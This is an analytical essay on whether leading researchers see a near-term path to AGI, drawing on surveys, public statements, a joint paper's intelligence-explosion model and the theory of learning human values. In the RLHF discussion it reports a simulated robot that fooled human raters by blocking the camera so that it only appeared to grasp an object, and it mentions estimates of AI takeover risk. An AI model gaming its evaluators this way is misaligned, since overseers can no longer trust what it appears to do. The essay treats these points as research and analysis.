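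It isn't always obvious whether a change extends current methods or departs from them, so a survey respondent in 2025 had to guess. Hassabis expects AGI to need further breakthroughs, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One is continual learning, the ability to learn from each new experience instead of only when developers run a new round of training. Another is world models, which are roughly a system's internal picture of how the world works. Continual learning will look like an extension in hindsight if researchers achieve it with a modest change to how they train large networks, but not if it takes a different kind of network and a different learning rule.

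AAAI also asked whether neural networks alone would be enough, which partly avoids this problem. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% thought they wouldn't be. A neural network with an improved design is still a neural network, so this answer seems to rule out extending current methods as well as scaling them. Taken at face value, it leaves at most 16% who could see a clear path, which is stronger evidence against the claim than the better-known 76%.

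But the 84% and the 76% seem inconsistent. Anyone who thinks neural networks alone can't reach AGI should also think that scaling up today's neural networks is unlikely to get there. Yet if the same people answered both questions, at least 8% of them said neural networks alone weren't enough but didn't say that scaling current approaches was unlikely to work. Perhaps they thought current approaches already include more than neural networks, such as search procedures and tools for running code. In that case, some of the 84% may have been rejecting neural networks without these additions, which no laboratory plans to rely on.

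I think the AAAI survey is good evidence that most of its respondents doubted that larger versions of early-2025 systems would become AGI. A majority probably also doubted that extended versions would, because the 84% is so large, but the questions aren't precise enough to be sure.

### Earlier polls and mistaken beliefs about colleagues

Doubts about scaling are older than the AAAI survey, and people who worked on language models had them too. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the study of how to get computers to handle human language, in May and June 2022. ChatGPT came out a few months later, so the survey doesn't measure what the field thinks now.

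The survey by Michael and colleagues asked respondents for their own opinions and for predictions of how others would answer. Respondents greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that scaling could solve real-world problems. They underestimated how many thought that linguistic structure mattered and how many valued inductive bias, the assumptions that designers build into a model before it sees any data. Respondents split almost exactly in half on questions about the importance of AGI.

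The survey shows that researchers can misjudge their colleagues' views on methods as well as on dates, and think the field has more faith in scaling than it does. This may be because the people who believed in scaling were producing the most talked-about results. The survey doesn't measure belief in a path to AGI, since it asked about solving real-world problems.

In an informal vote at AAAI's 2019 conference, a debate audience also rejected the motion that "The AI community today should continue to focus mostly on ML [machine learning] methods". CAIDA's *AAAI AI Debate moderated by Kevin Leyton-Brown* (2019) reports that a large majority voted against it, even though more than two-thirds of the papers submitted to AAAI were related to machine learning.

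The show of hands is weak evidence of researchers' views on AGI, partly because it followed a debate that was, by all accounts, very funny. According to RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's AI research group, audience members pointed out that all four debaters were machine-learning experts, which made the case against the motion partly an argument for its own sake. The motion was also about what the field should work on, so someone could vote against it without having any opinion about AGI.

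Still, the audience's vote and most of the submissions went in opposite directions. Researchers may work on popular methods because those methods get results, jobs and funding, whatever they think the field as a whole should do. In AAAI's 2025 survey, 74% of those who answered the question about the effects of hype agreed that hype drives the directions of AI research. If they are right, researchers' beliefs about AGI may influence what they work on less than the second claim requires.

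### What has happened to the missing capabilities

According to The Decoder, the AAAI panel said the systems of the time lacked long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory for events, and were weak at causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world. These were the panel's views, though many of the survey's respondents presumably had similar gaps in mind.

Systems have clearly improved at long tasks, which require at least some planning. The best result on METR's measure of software tasks roughly doubled in the spring of 2026. But a three-hour programming task is still far from a year-long project, and most plans outside software are harder to check.

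Progress on memory was much slower, at least until the second half of 2025. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* describes an "AGI score" that compares models with well-educated people on ten equally weighted capabilities. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 57%. Most of the gain came from mathematics, handling images and sound, and a much larger context window (the amount of material a model can take in at once). The largest remaining challenges appeared to be visual processing and continual learning.

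The blog post *Continual Learning* points out that, on the same definition of AGI, models had made effectively no progress on storing long-term memories. Each capability is worth ten points, so a model that can't store long-term memories can't score above 90%. A sceptic can reasonably say that this is what we'd expect if current methods lack something basic. A believer in extending current methods can reply that a model with a large enough context window and the ability to keep notes may not need to learn the way people do. The score doesn't settle this, because it doesn't measure how hard the remaining gaps will be to close.

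The panel itself was less sure about the limits of current methods than the 76% might suggest. In the chapter on embodied AI, AAAI says researchers may already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks for an intelligent agent that can act in the world. The chapter on reasoning lists whether further breakthroughs are needed as an open question. Experts' opinions about what a method can't do also sometimes become outdated quickly. In the chapter on ethics and safety, the panel recalls that only five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system's behaviour with plain-English instructions.

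### Doubting the route and expecting AGI soon

In the more recent Cybernews poll, about half of the researchers said that AGI still needs a fundamental discovery. This is a stronger claim than saying that scaling isn't enough, because someone who expects gradual improvements to lead to AGI would agree that scaling isn't enough but deny that a fundamental discovery is needed. The drop from AAAI's 76% to about 50% is what we'd expect if a fair number of researchers think that extending current methods will work but scaling them won't, so it doesn't show that researchers have become more optimistic.

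The poll also asked the same people when they expected AGI. All but 35 of the 103 thought it was already here or at most five years away. About 51 said that a fundamental discovery is still needed, so at least about 16 must have held both views.

A researcher can expect AGI within ten years and still tell AAAI that current approaches are unlikely to produce it. For example, she might think there is a 30% chance that current methods will produce AGI in that time. If they don't, she thinks there is a 40% chance that somebody will discover what's missing and use it to build AGI within the same ten years. Her total probability of AGI within ten years is then 30% plus 40% of the remaining 70%, or 58%.

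We can also use the poll to estimate how many people see both a clear path to AGI and an early date for it. About half didn't say that AGI needs a fundamental discovery, so at most about half could hold both beliefs. The 22% who think AGI already exists presumably hold both, since they can hardly believe that the discovery lies ahead. The share is therefore between about 22% and 50%. Even this poll, which has the earliest dates, shows no sign of a majority who see a clear near-term path.

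The larger surveys suggest that fewer researchers see a near-term path to AGI. About a fifth of AI Impacts' 2023 respondents expected HLMI within ten years, and at least 76% of AAAI's considered scaling unlikely to produce AGI. But between two-fifths and a half of AI Impacts' respondents expected HLMI within twenty years. If the two samples had similar views, the field doesn't divide simply into believers and sceptics, because at least 16% of researchers expected HLMI within twenty years while doubting that scaling would produce it.

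These researchers matter for the second claim because their belief in an early date gives them a reason to hurry with value learning. But they can't tell from the date what kind of system it will have to work on. If they put it off, it might be because they don't know what the missing discovery will look like, rather than because they see a clear path to AGI.

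## What leading researchers say in public

Surveys give us little information about the people at the top of the field, so this section relies on their public statements. Anyone free to pick which researchers to quote can find support for almost any view, so we have to choose the researchers before looking at their opinions.

We count researchers as leading if they won a Turing Award for deep learning or reinforcement learning, or if they direct the science at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the award for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton later shared it for reinforcement learning. From the laboratories, we include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; and Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist.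 Amodei is a chief executive, but he was also the last-named author, usually the most senior, of the 2020 paper on scaling laws for language models.

Authorship of the field's most cited papers would be another reasonable test, but it's hard to use for a count because hundreds of people pass it and most have never publicly given a date for AGI. It would also include Jack Clark, a former journalist and co-founder of Anthropic who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper with 30 others. The table includes two people who pass only this test, because the press quotes them so often. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 image-recognition paper that set off the current boom, and Andrej Karpathy co-wrote the paper on the ImageNet competition, where that system became known. The count at the end excludes them and uses the other nine people in the table.

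| Researcher | Employer at the time | Statement | Date | What would arrive | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Anthropic | January 2026 | perhaps two years away | AI better than people at essentially everything | scaling, then AI that builds its successors |
| Pachocki | OpenAI | September 2026 | no year; big jumps in "the next few years" | AI that improves itself | scaling, then AI that does AI research |
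| Legg | Google DeepMind | December 2025 | even odds by 2028 | the mental tasks a typical person can do | current methods, with gaps he expects to close |
| Hassabis | Google DeepMind | January 2026 | even odds by the end of the decade | every human mental ability, including the most creative | one or two more breakthroughs |
| Hinton | University of Toronto | November 2026 | could be three to ten years | AI smarter than people | not stated |
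| Bengio | Université de Montréal, LawZero | September 2026 | no year for AGI | most AI research automated within a few years | AI that does AI research |
| Barto | University of Massachusetts Amherst | September 2026 | no year for AGI | same as Bengio | same as Bengio |
| LeCun | AMI Labs | January 2026 | no year | humanlike intelligence | world models, not language models |
| Sutton | University of Alberta | September 2025 | no year | an agent that learns as it acts | learning from experience, not language models |
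| Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | 5 to 20 years | AI that learns as well as a person | new ideas about generalisation |
| Karpathy | Eureka Labs | October 2025 | about ten years | AI that does any economically valuable task as well as a person | several missing abilities |

Sutton, Sutskever and Karpathy spoke about a year ago, before AI systems wrote most of the code at the companies that build them. Their predicted dates for AGI may have changed since then.

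### Current methods, and then AI that does the research

Amodei and Pachocki both think that scaling will take us from today's systems to an AI that can do AI research, and that this AI could then do much of the remaining work.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) traces OpenAI's faith in scaling to about 2017, when larger training runs consistently gave better results in several projects at once, including robotics and language modelling. The company then bought far more computing power than it had planned and concentrated on a few research directions that could use it. New algorithms have mattered since then, but Pachocki sees them "largely as discoveries along the path of scaling", because the people who find useful ones tend to have a lot of computing power. If he's right, a laboratory that keeps scaling will also find ways to extend current methods, so the distinction between scaling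 and extending them matters less than it seemed to in the AAAI survey.

Amodei has believed something similar for just as long. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he said he still held the hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute". By his account, models have gone from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student, and then to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work, within a year or two of when he expected. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he considers "powerful AI" likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two.

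Published curves for pre-training show a model's errors falling steadily as computing power grows over many orders of magnitude. Patel made the good objection that nobody has published an equivalent law for reinforcement learning, which now produces much of the progress. Pachocki says he bases his expectation of continued progress on internal results, which outsiders can't check.

The evidence about automated research is more public, though most of it still comes from the companies. Anthropic says AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Clark co-wrote the Anthropic report that contains this figure. Anthropic also says that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision,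 up from 1% in March. OpenAI claims that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). In October 2025, OpenAI set a target of having a fully fledged automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI has become better at building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wanted legal speed limits to stop this process from running to completion.

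The best argument for a short path is that people don't need to know how to build AGI if they know how to build a good enough AI researcher. It is the best because it answers people who say that something is missing. If AGI needs a new idea, the AI researcher can look for it.

But it also stretches the meaning of "clear". Someone who thinks current methods will produce an automated researcher, which will then invent a completely different kind of AI, can't describe the second half of the path, so they don't see a clear path in the narrow sense used here. Pachocki and Amodei seem to see one, since both expect scaling to keep working, but other people who expect automated research may not.

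The figures may also make automated research look closer than it is. Writing code is only part of research, and it is an unusually easy part to check. Pachocki admits that current algorithms improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify, and the ability to choose a good research problem is very hard to quantify. In an October 2026 interview covered in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), Hinton said he had discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed the experiments, ran the code and reported results in minutes. This would previously have taken about a week. But picking the idea and interpreting the results still depended on his decades of experience. Chan and colleagues write that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

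Pachocki thinks an AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. He doesn't say when AGI will arrive or that it's the right milestone, so he could be right about the next few years even if AGI, as defined here, takes much longer.

His essay also calls alignment the core problem in AI research, by which he mainly means getting AI to hold human values and act on them in unfamiliar situations. We would expect him to write the opposite if people who see a path neglect value learning, as the building prediction implies. However, writing that alignment is the core problem is much easier than working on it.

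### Soon, but with ideas missing

Hassabis and Legg both help run Google DeepMind, but they describe the work remaining before AGI differently. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis gave even odds of AGI by the end of the decade but thought it might need one or two more breakthroughs, in learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, or reasoning and planning. On the laboratory's podcast in December 2025, Legg gave even odds of AGI by 2028. He agreed that continual learning was a weakness but saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing it.

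Part of this disagreement comes from their definitions. Legg's "minimal AGI" only has to do the mental tasks that people can typically do. Hassabis wants a system that can match the greatest scientists and artists, so he could agree with Legg about every fact and still predict a later date for AGI.

Current models lack continual learning because their parameters stop changing when training ends. A new employee who makes a mistake on Monday can be better at the job by Friday. A deployed model can keep notes, or reread the week's conversations if they fit into its context window, but its parameters don't change. Karpathy considered this one of the main reasons AI agents couldn't yet replace employees or interns, and he expected working through this and the other problems to take about a decade.

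Developers can't simply keep training a network on new material. The same parameters store everything the network has learned, so adjusting them to fit the new material can damage what they stored before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples in with the new ones helps, but that takes a lot of computation for a huge model and is hard to do separately for each user.

One way around this is to retrain the model at intervals. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can improve the same model repeatedly after its main training. If they did this every few weeks on everything that millions of copies had encountered, the model would learn slowly from each experience but have far more experiences than any person. Whether that would be enough depends on how well the model generalises. Poor generalisation is the other gap that Hassabis and Sutskever stress.

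Generalising means applying what you have learned to new situations. People can often do this after very few examples. DeepMind's AlphaStar, by contrast, first learned by imitating 971,000 recorded games of StarCraft II. At ten minutes a game, that is more than 18 years of continuous play, and AlphaStar then needed a great deal of reinforcement learning to reach the top level.

Sutskever believes this gap explains why models do well on tests and still make silly mistakes at work. On Patel's podcast in November 2025, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like an extreme version of the first. Developers see a weakness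 on a test and build training exercises that look like the test, so the model becomes good at the test.

He was more optimistic in 2023, when he didn't expect language models to be an economic disappointment and named unreliability as the most likely reason if they were. By 2025 he thought that the age of scaling was ending and that the field had to go back to research, though with much bigger computers. His range of 5 to 20 years would fit even odds of AGI by either 2035 or 2040, so we can't tell from it whether he expects AGI in the near term as defined here.

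People who trust current methods can answer that inefficient training matters little if you only have to do it once. A company can give one model the equivalent of thousands of years of practice and then run millions of copies. That argument holds as long as there is enough to practise on. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have found a substitute in mathematics and programming, where a model can generate its own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. It's much less obvious what would replace text in biology or management, where checking an attempt may take months.

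In their recent statements, Hinton and Bengio worry much more about how fast AI is moving than about what it lacks, although they are often listed among the researchers who think AGI still needs new ideas. According to a 2026 report in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, Hinton thinks AI could be smarter than people in three to ten years and that we may have only a year or two to prepare. "Could" makes this a weak claim, since someone who gives AI a 30% chance of overtaking people within ten years could say the same thing.

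### Language models as the wrong route

LeCun thinks large language models learn from the wrong material. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. That comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much data as a large language model gets from text. Reading that text would take a person hundreds of thousands of years. The child learns that dropped cups fall and that people still exist when they leave the room. LeCun argues that most of this knowledge was never written down, so a model can't learn it from any amount of text.

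Training a model to predict video, the obvious fix, is much harder than training one to predict text. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video, and most of the differences between them, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree, don't matter. LeCun proposes a world model that first turns its input into an abstract description and then predicts only how that description will change. The system could plan by trying out different actions in the model and choosing one that leads to its goal.

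He has also argued that language models are bound to fail at long tasks. They write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each token has a small chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is (1 − e)^n. With a 0.1% chance of error per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is right about 0.005% of the time.

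Recent results are hard to reconcile with this argument. In 2023 the best systems could do tasks that took experts seconds, and now they do tasks that take experts hours to days. Chan and colleagues use a figure of about 500,000 tokens for an AI's work on a research task that would take a person a day. To produce that many tokens without an error half the time, a model could make only about one error per 700,000 tokens. Nobody thinks language models are that accurate. They make mistakes often, but reinforcement learning has made them better at noticing and fixing those mistakes, so the errors don't compound as the formula assumes.

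LeCun's argument about the physical world is stronger. Almost all of the impressive results come from work that people do on a computer, and a model can become excellent at programming without being able to load a dishwasher. His critics can reply that an automated researcher might solve robotics too, but that is a prediction, and the gap in physical skills still exists.

Sutton raised a different objection on Patel's podcast in September 2025. He said that language models imitate what people write and have no goal in the outside world. An agent that acts can learn from the difference between what it predicted and what happened. A model trained to predict the next word gets feedback only on what a person wrote next, not on what was true or what worked. Sutton wants agents that keep learning from the results of their actions for as long as they exist. He thinks language models are a dead end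 because starting with imitation gives researchers no solid basis for that kind of learning.

People who believe in scaling often quote Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which he argued that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. But he now regards language models as another example of relying on human knowledge, because they learn so much from human text.

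Sutton's description fits the language models of 2022 better than today's. A model that writes a program, runs it and is rewarded only if it works is learning from the consequences of its own actions. Sutton could still point out that this happens only during training, and mostly on problems where a computer can check the answer. His disagreement with the laboratories is then about how far such training will spread beyond programming and mathematics, and whether AI has to keep learning after its release.

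### The joint paper on an intelligence explosion

At the end of September 2026, researchers who compete with or openly criticise one another published a paper together. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Barto, Pachocki and Clark, as well as people who work on law, economics or philosophy. Clark, Pachocki and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). LeCun took no part, as HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* reports. Sutton, who shared the Turing Award with Barto, did not take part either.

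Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. They focus on software improvements because a lab can use a better model in its research almost immediately, while building factories for better chips takes years.

They estimate that OpenAI could run between 2 million and 200 million automated researchers. The company can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. At 500,000 tokens for a day of research, that is enough for 20 million researchers, and the range allows for a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models do.

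Whether progress would then speed up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues write A for the quality of the software and E for the amount of research labour, and assume that A grows at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ.

A larger λ means extra researchers help more, and a larger β means new ideas get harder to find as the software improves. If AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. If r is below 1, each improvement makes the next one slower.

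Historical data from three areas of AI research gives average values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

These numbers are less certain than the calculation makes them look. The central estimates of r for the three areas lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but for two of them the 90% range extends well below 1, in one case to 0.38. The data also comes from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high.

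The equation also leaves out computing power and data. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and the limited evidence suggests that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't shorten an experiment unless they change how it works. Some tasks may also be hard to automate and delay everything else. Chan and colleagues discuss all of these problems and conclude only that an explosion is possible. They think productivity gains so far are too small to start one.

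They are more confident about automation itself. If current trends continue, they expect AI to take over most, and perhaps all, of the work of AI research within a few years. They tentatively extrapolate that AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, assuming that the length of task AI can complete keeps doubling about every three months, as it has since 2024. At that rate, the length grows 256-fold in two years, compared with about 11-fold at the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months.

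The paper gives no date for AGI, and its authors don't claim that current methods will produce it. The software improvements they consider include "novel paradigms in AI", so someone could sign it while believing that AGI needs a fundamental discovery. They also accept that AI may become superhuman in narrow domains such as mathematics long before it does so in general. Hinton's, Bengio's and Barto's signatures are good evidence that they take very fast progress seriously, but weak evidence that they see a clear path to AGI.

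### Who benefits and who gets quoted

Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Investors will pay a lot for a company whose product may soon outperform everyone at everything, even if its chief executive presents that prospect as a warning. Quartz described an earlier essay of his as partly a positioning statement.

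Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家Pachocki称AI是长出来的，引发安全与控制争议* (2026), a commentary from China, argues that audits and mandatory safety standards would entrench the leading companies' position in law, and that a slowdown would keep everyone else permanently behind. The commentator also finds it contradictory that Pachocki says people can't fully understand these systems and are losing some of their ability to monitor them, yet proposes building an automated researcher to help solve the problem. The commentator has his own stake, because he wants China to keep up its pace. His complaint is mostly about what Pachocki wants governments to do, and Pachocki could be wrong about that and still be sincere about how fast AI is improving.

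Some of what the laboratory leaders say is awkward for their own companies. Pachocki writes that no laboratory, which includes his own, has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, a claim unlikely to reassure investors. Hassabis calls current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI while his company sells them. That also makes his statement stronger evidence of what he believes than the same statement from a competitor.

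Sceptics have commercial interests too. LeCun's company works on world models, and Sutskever's makes little sense as a business if anyone with enough computers can reach superintelligence by scaling. Everyone on the list who runs a company believes in roughly the route their company is taking. This doesn't mean they are lying, since people presumably start companies around ideas they already believe in, but it does make their support for those routes uninformative.

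Hinton, Bengio and Barto have less to gain from high valuations. Hinton left Google in 2023, though he has a book coming out. Their support for the joint paper is therefore useful evidence that worries about rapid progress aren't just marketing. But it isn't fully independent, because much of what they know about automated research comes from figures that Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish.

Amodei's and Pachocki's views aren't fully independent of each other either. Both trace their belief in scaling to 2017, when they worked at OpenAI. Sutskever was there too, but he now thinks scaling isn't enough.

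Press coverage can make one opinion look like many. In November 2026, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a lecture in Toronto at an event that Hinton organises. Hinton had been telling people that AI might become smarter than us within ten years. According to Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026), Hinton then said that Christiano thought "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months". La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) and NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir* (2026) carried versions of the same warning in French and Turkish. A reader who saw all three might think that researchers across the field had shortened their timelines, but the coverage came from Hinton repeating what Christiano had told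 him.

The event being predicted also changed along the way. Christiano was talking about an AI takeover, in which AI systems rather than people decide what happens on Earth. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%. In Toronto he called takeover something like a coin flip if laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. Both are probabilities of a disaster, so we can't infer from them when he gives AGI even odds.

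TechRadar's *AGI is a pipe dream until we solve one big problem* (2025) reports from the NeurIPS conference that "all agreed" scaling had stopped delivering meaningful returns, but it doesn't name any researcher who said so. Such agreement seems unlikely, because thousands of people attend NeurIPS, including some from laboratories that were spending billions on scaling at the time.

### How many see a clear near-term path

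Five of the nine researchers, a bare majority, probably expect AGI within ten years, though that doesn't show that they see a clear path to it. Amodei, Hassabis and Legg all expect AGI, or something more demanding, in that time. Pachocki gives no year but almost certainly agrees, and Hinton probably does.

Far fewer have said that current methods will lead to AGI. Amodei and Pachocki have come close enough to saying so to be counted among them. Legg probably belongs with them, since he expects AGI by 2028 and sees no fundamental obstacle. Hassabis doesn't, because he thinks more breakthroughs may be needed, and LeCun and Sutton entirely reject current methods as a route to AGI. Hinton, Bengio and Barto haven't said clearly whether they think current methods will suffice.

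The number who see a clear near-term path is therefore between two and six, most likely around three or four. For a majority, at least two of the three researchers whose views are unclear would have to see such a path, and their signatures on the joint paper don't establish that they do. Adding Sutskever and Karpathy to the list would raise the majority to six of eleven, so all three would have to see one.

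The result also depends heavily on who counts as a leading researcher. Three of the four laboratory leaders probably see a clear near-term path to AGI. Two of the five Turing Award winners have plainly said that they don't see one, and the other three haven't plainly said either way.

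## Value learning and the arguments for leaving it until later

Researchers give several reasons for putting off value learning, only some of which depend on seeing a path to AGI. We need to know what makes value learning hard before we can judge these reasons.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that maximises a given reward, a number for how good each outcome is. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain someone's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out methods for this in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000).

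Ng and Russell assumed that the person being observed acts optimally, so each action must lead to at least as much expected reward as any alternative in that situation. These comparisons rule out some possible rewards but leave far too many. A reward of zero for everything, for example, fits any behaviour, because no action is ever better than another. They therefore added tie-breakers, such as preferring rewards that make the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin. These are sensible, but the designer chooses them rather than inferring them from the behaviour.

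Someone going about their day also isn't trying to teach the machine anything. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues modelled the problem as a game between a person and a robot. Both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the robot a reason to find out and the person a reason to help.

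Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) illustrates this with Harriet and her robot Robbie, who make paperclips and staples. Harriet goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 51 cents to Harriet and a paperclip 49. If she ignores Robbie and picks the option worth most on her own turn, she makes two staples. Robbie concludes that she likes staples and makes 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each, she gives up two cents, but Robbie can tell that she values them about equally. He makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.

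A robot that isn't sure what Harriet wants also has a reason to let her switch it off, because her reaching for the switch suggests she dislikes what it's doing. But all of this depends on the robot interpreting her behaviour correctly. If it has the wrong idea about how her choices relate to her wishes, watching her for longer may only make it more confident in the wrong answer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons of pairs of outputs instead of their everyday behaviour. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the outputs that people pick. They then use reinforcement learning to make the main model produce high-scoring outputs, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. In OpenAI's 2017 experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip without anyone having to define one, using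 about 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

All of these methods need a rule that connects what people choose to what they want. A common one, and the basis of most RLHF, is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(R_A − R_B))).

Here P(A) is the probability that someone picks A over B, and R_A and R_B are the rewards, or how much each option is really worth to them. The number b measures how closely their choices follow those rewards. If b is large, they nearly always pick the better option. If b is zero, they choose at random, and if it's negative, they tend to pick the worse one.

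### Why the same choices fit opposite values

Suppose Maya chooses every night between watching another episode of a series (A) and going to bed (B), and she watches the episode 90% of the time. Solving the formula for the reward gap gives R_A − R_B = ln(0.9/0.1) / b, or about 2.2/b.

| b | Reward gap | What Maya wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | another episode |
| 10 | 0.22 | another episode, by a smaller margin |
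| −1 | −2.2 | sleep, though she usually chooses the episode |

All three rows predict the same behaviour, so watching Maya for another thousand nights would measure the 90% more precisely but wouldn't show which row is right.

The difference between the first two rows is harmless if b is the same for every choice Maya makes, because multiplying all of her rewards by ten doesn't change which option is best. The difference matters when people choose more reliably in some areas than in others. Say that b is 10 when Maya picks lunch and 1 when she picks a pension fund, and that she picks her favourite 90% of the time in both cases. The pension choice then matters ten times as much to her as the lunch choice, but a machine that uses the same b for both would treat them as equally important.

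Getting the sign wrong is worse, because the machine would then help Maya stay up every night when she wants to sleep. Assuming b is always positive would usually work, but people do persistently act against their own wishes, and those are often the cases where they most want help. Asking Maya what she wants would probably help a lot, but her answer is also behaviour, so the machine still needs some assumption about how her answers relate to her wishes.

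Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this result in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They treat a person as a reward plus a planner, a process that turns the reward into behaviour. For any reward and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. They showed that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when there are too many, doesn't help here, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the person gets a reward for doing exactly what they do. Another reverses the signs of both the reward and the planner in a reasonable explanation, so that the person wants the opposite of what we thought and is perfectly bad at getting it.

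A machine therefore needs assumptions about which choices are mistakes, and it can't learn them from behaviour alone. The proof doesn't establish how many assumptions the machine needs. People understand each other's wishes well enough to live together, so a fairly good set of assumptions must exist, even if nobody has managed to write it down.

RLHF includes assumptions like this too. In the 2017 experiment, OpenAI's researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which covers occasional slips but not errors that everyone makes. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the people comparing the clips, and it would have fooled them in the same way if OpenAI had collected more comparisons.

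### What Cannell and Christiano disagreed about

In 2015 Jacob Cannell, who was developing neural-network software, and Paul Christiano debated this problem in the comments on Kaj_Sotala's post *Concept Safety* on the forum LessWrong. Cannell wanted to train a large model on records of human behaviour, with one component representing people's goals, and then give that component to a more capable AI.

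Christiano asked Cannell to consider an easier problem, in which you have unlimited time and know what a person would do in every possible situation. He asked whether you could then work out which outcomes were good. Cannell thought you could, and guessed that a few hundred lines of code would be enough to describe the structure the model needed.

Christiano replied that such a model might predict people well, but this is "just not enough to do anything with". Designers can put a box labelled "utility function" in the model, but if they train the model only to make good predictions, nothing ensures that the person's values end up in the box. For example, the box might give one point whenever the latest action matches what the rest of the model expects the person to do. This would fit the data better than a truthful account of the person's goals, because it would also reproduce all their mistakes.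 A more capable AI that used this box as its goal would not pursue what the person wants.

Cannell partly accepted this. After writing out some equations, he saw that the part of his model meant to describe the world could end up describing goals, and vice versa. He suggested training the world part first and limiting its size to that of the human cortex. By the end of the exchange, it seemed to him that a full version of IRL would require reverse engineering the brain.

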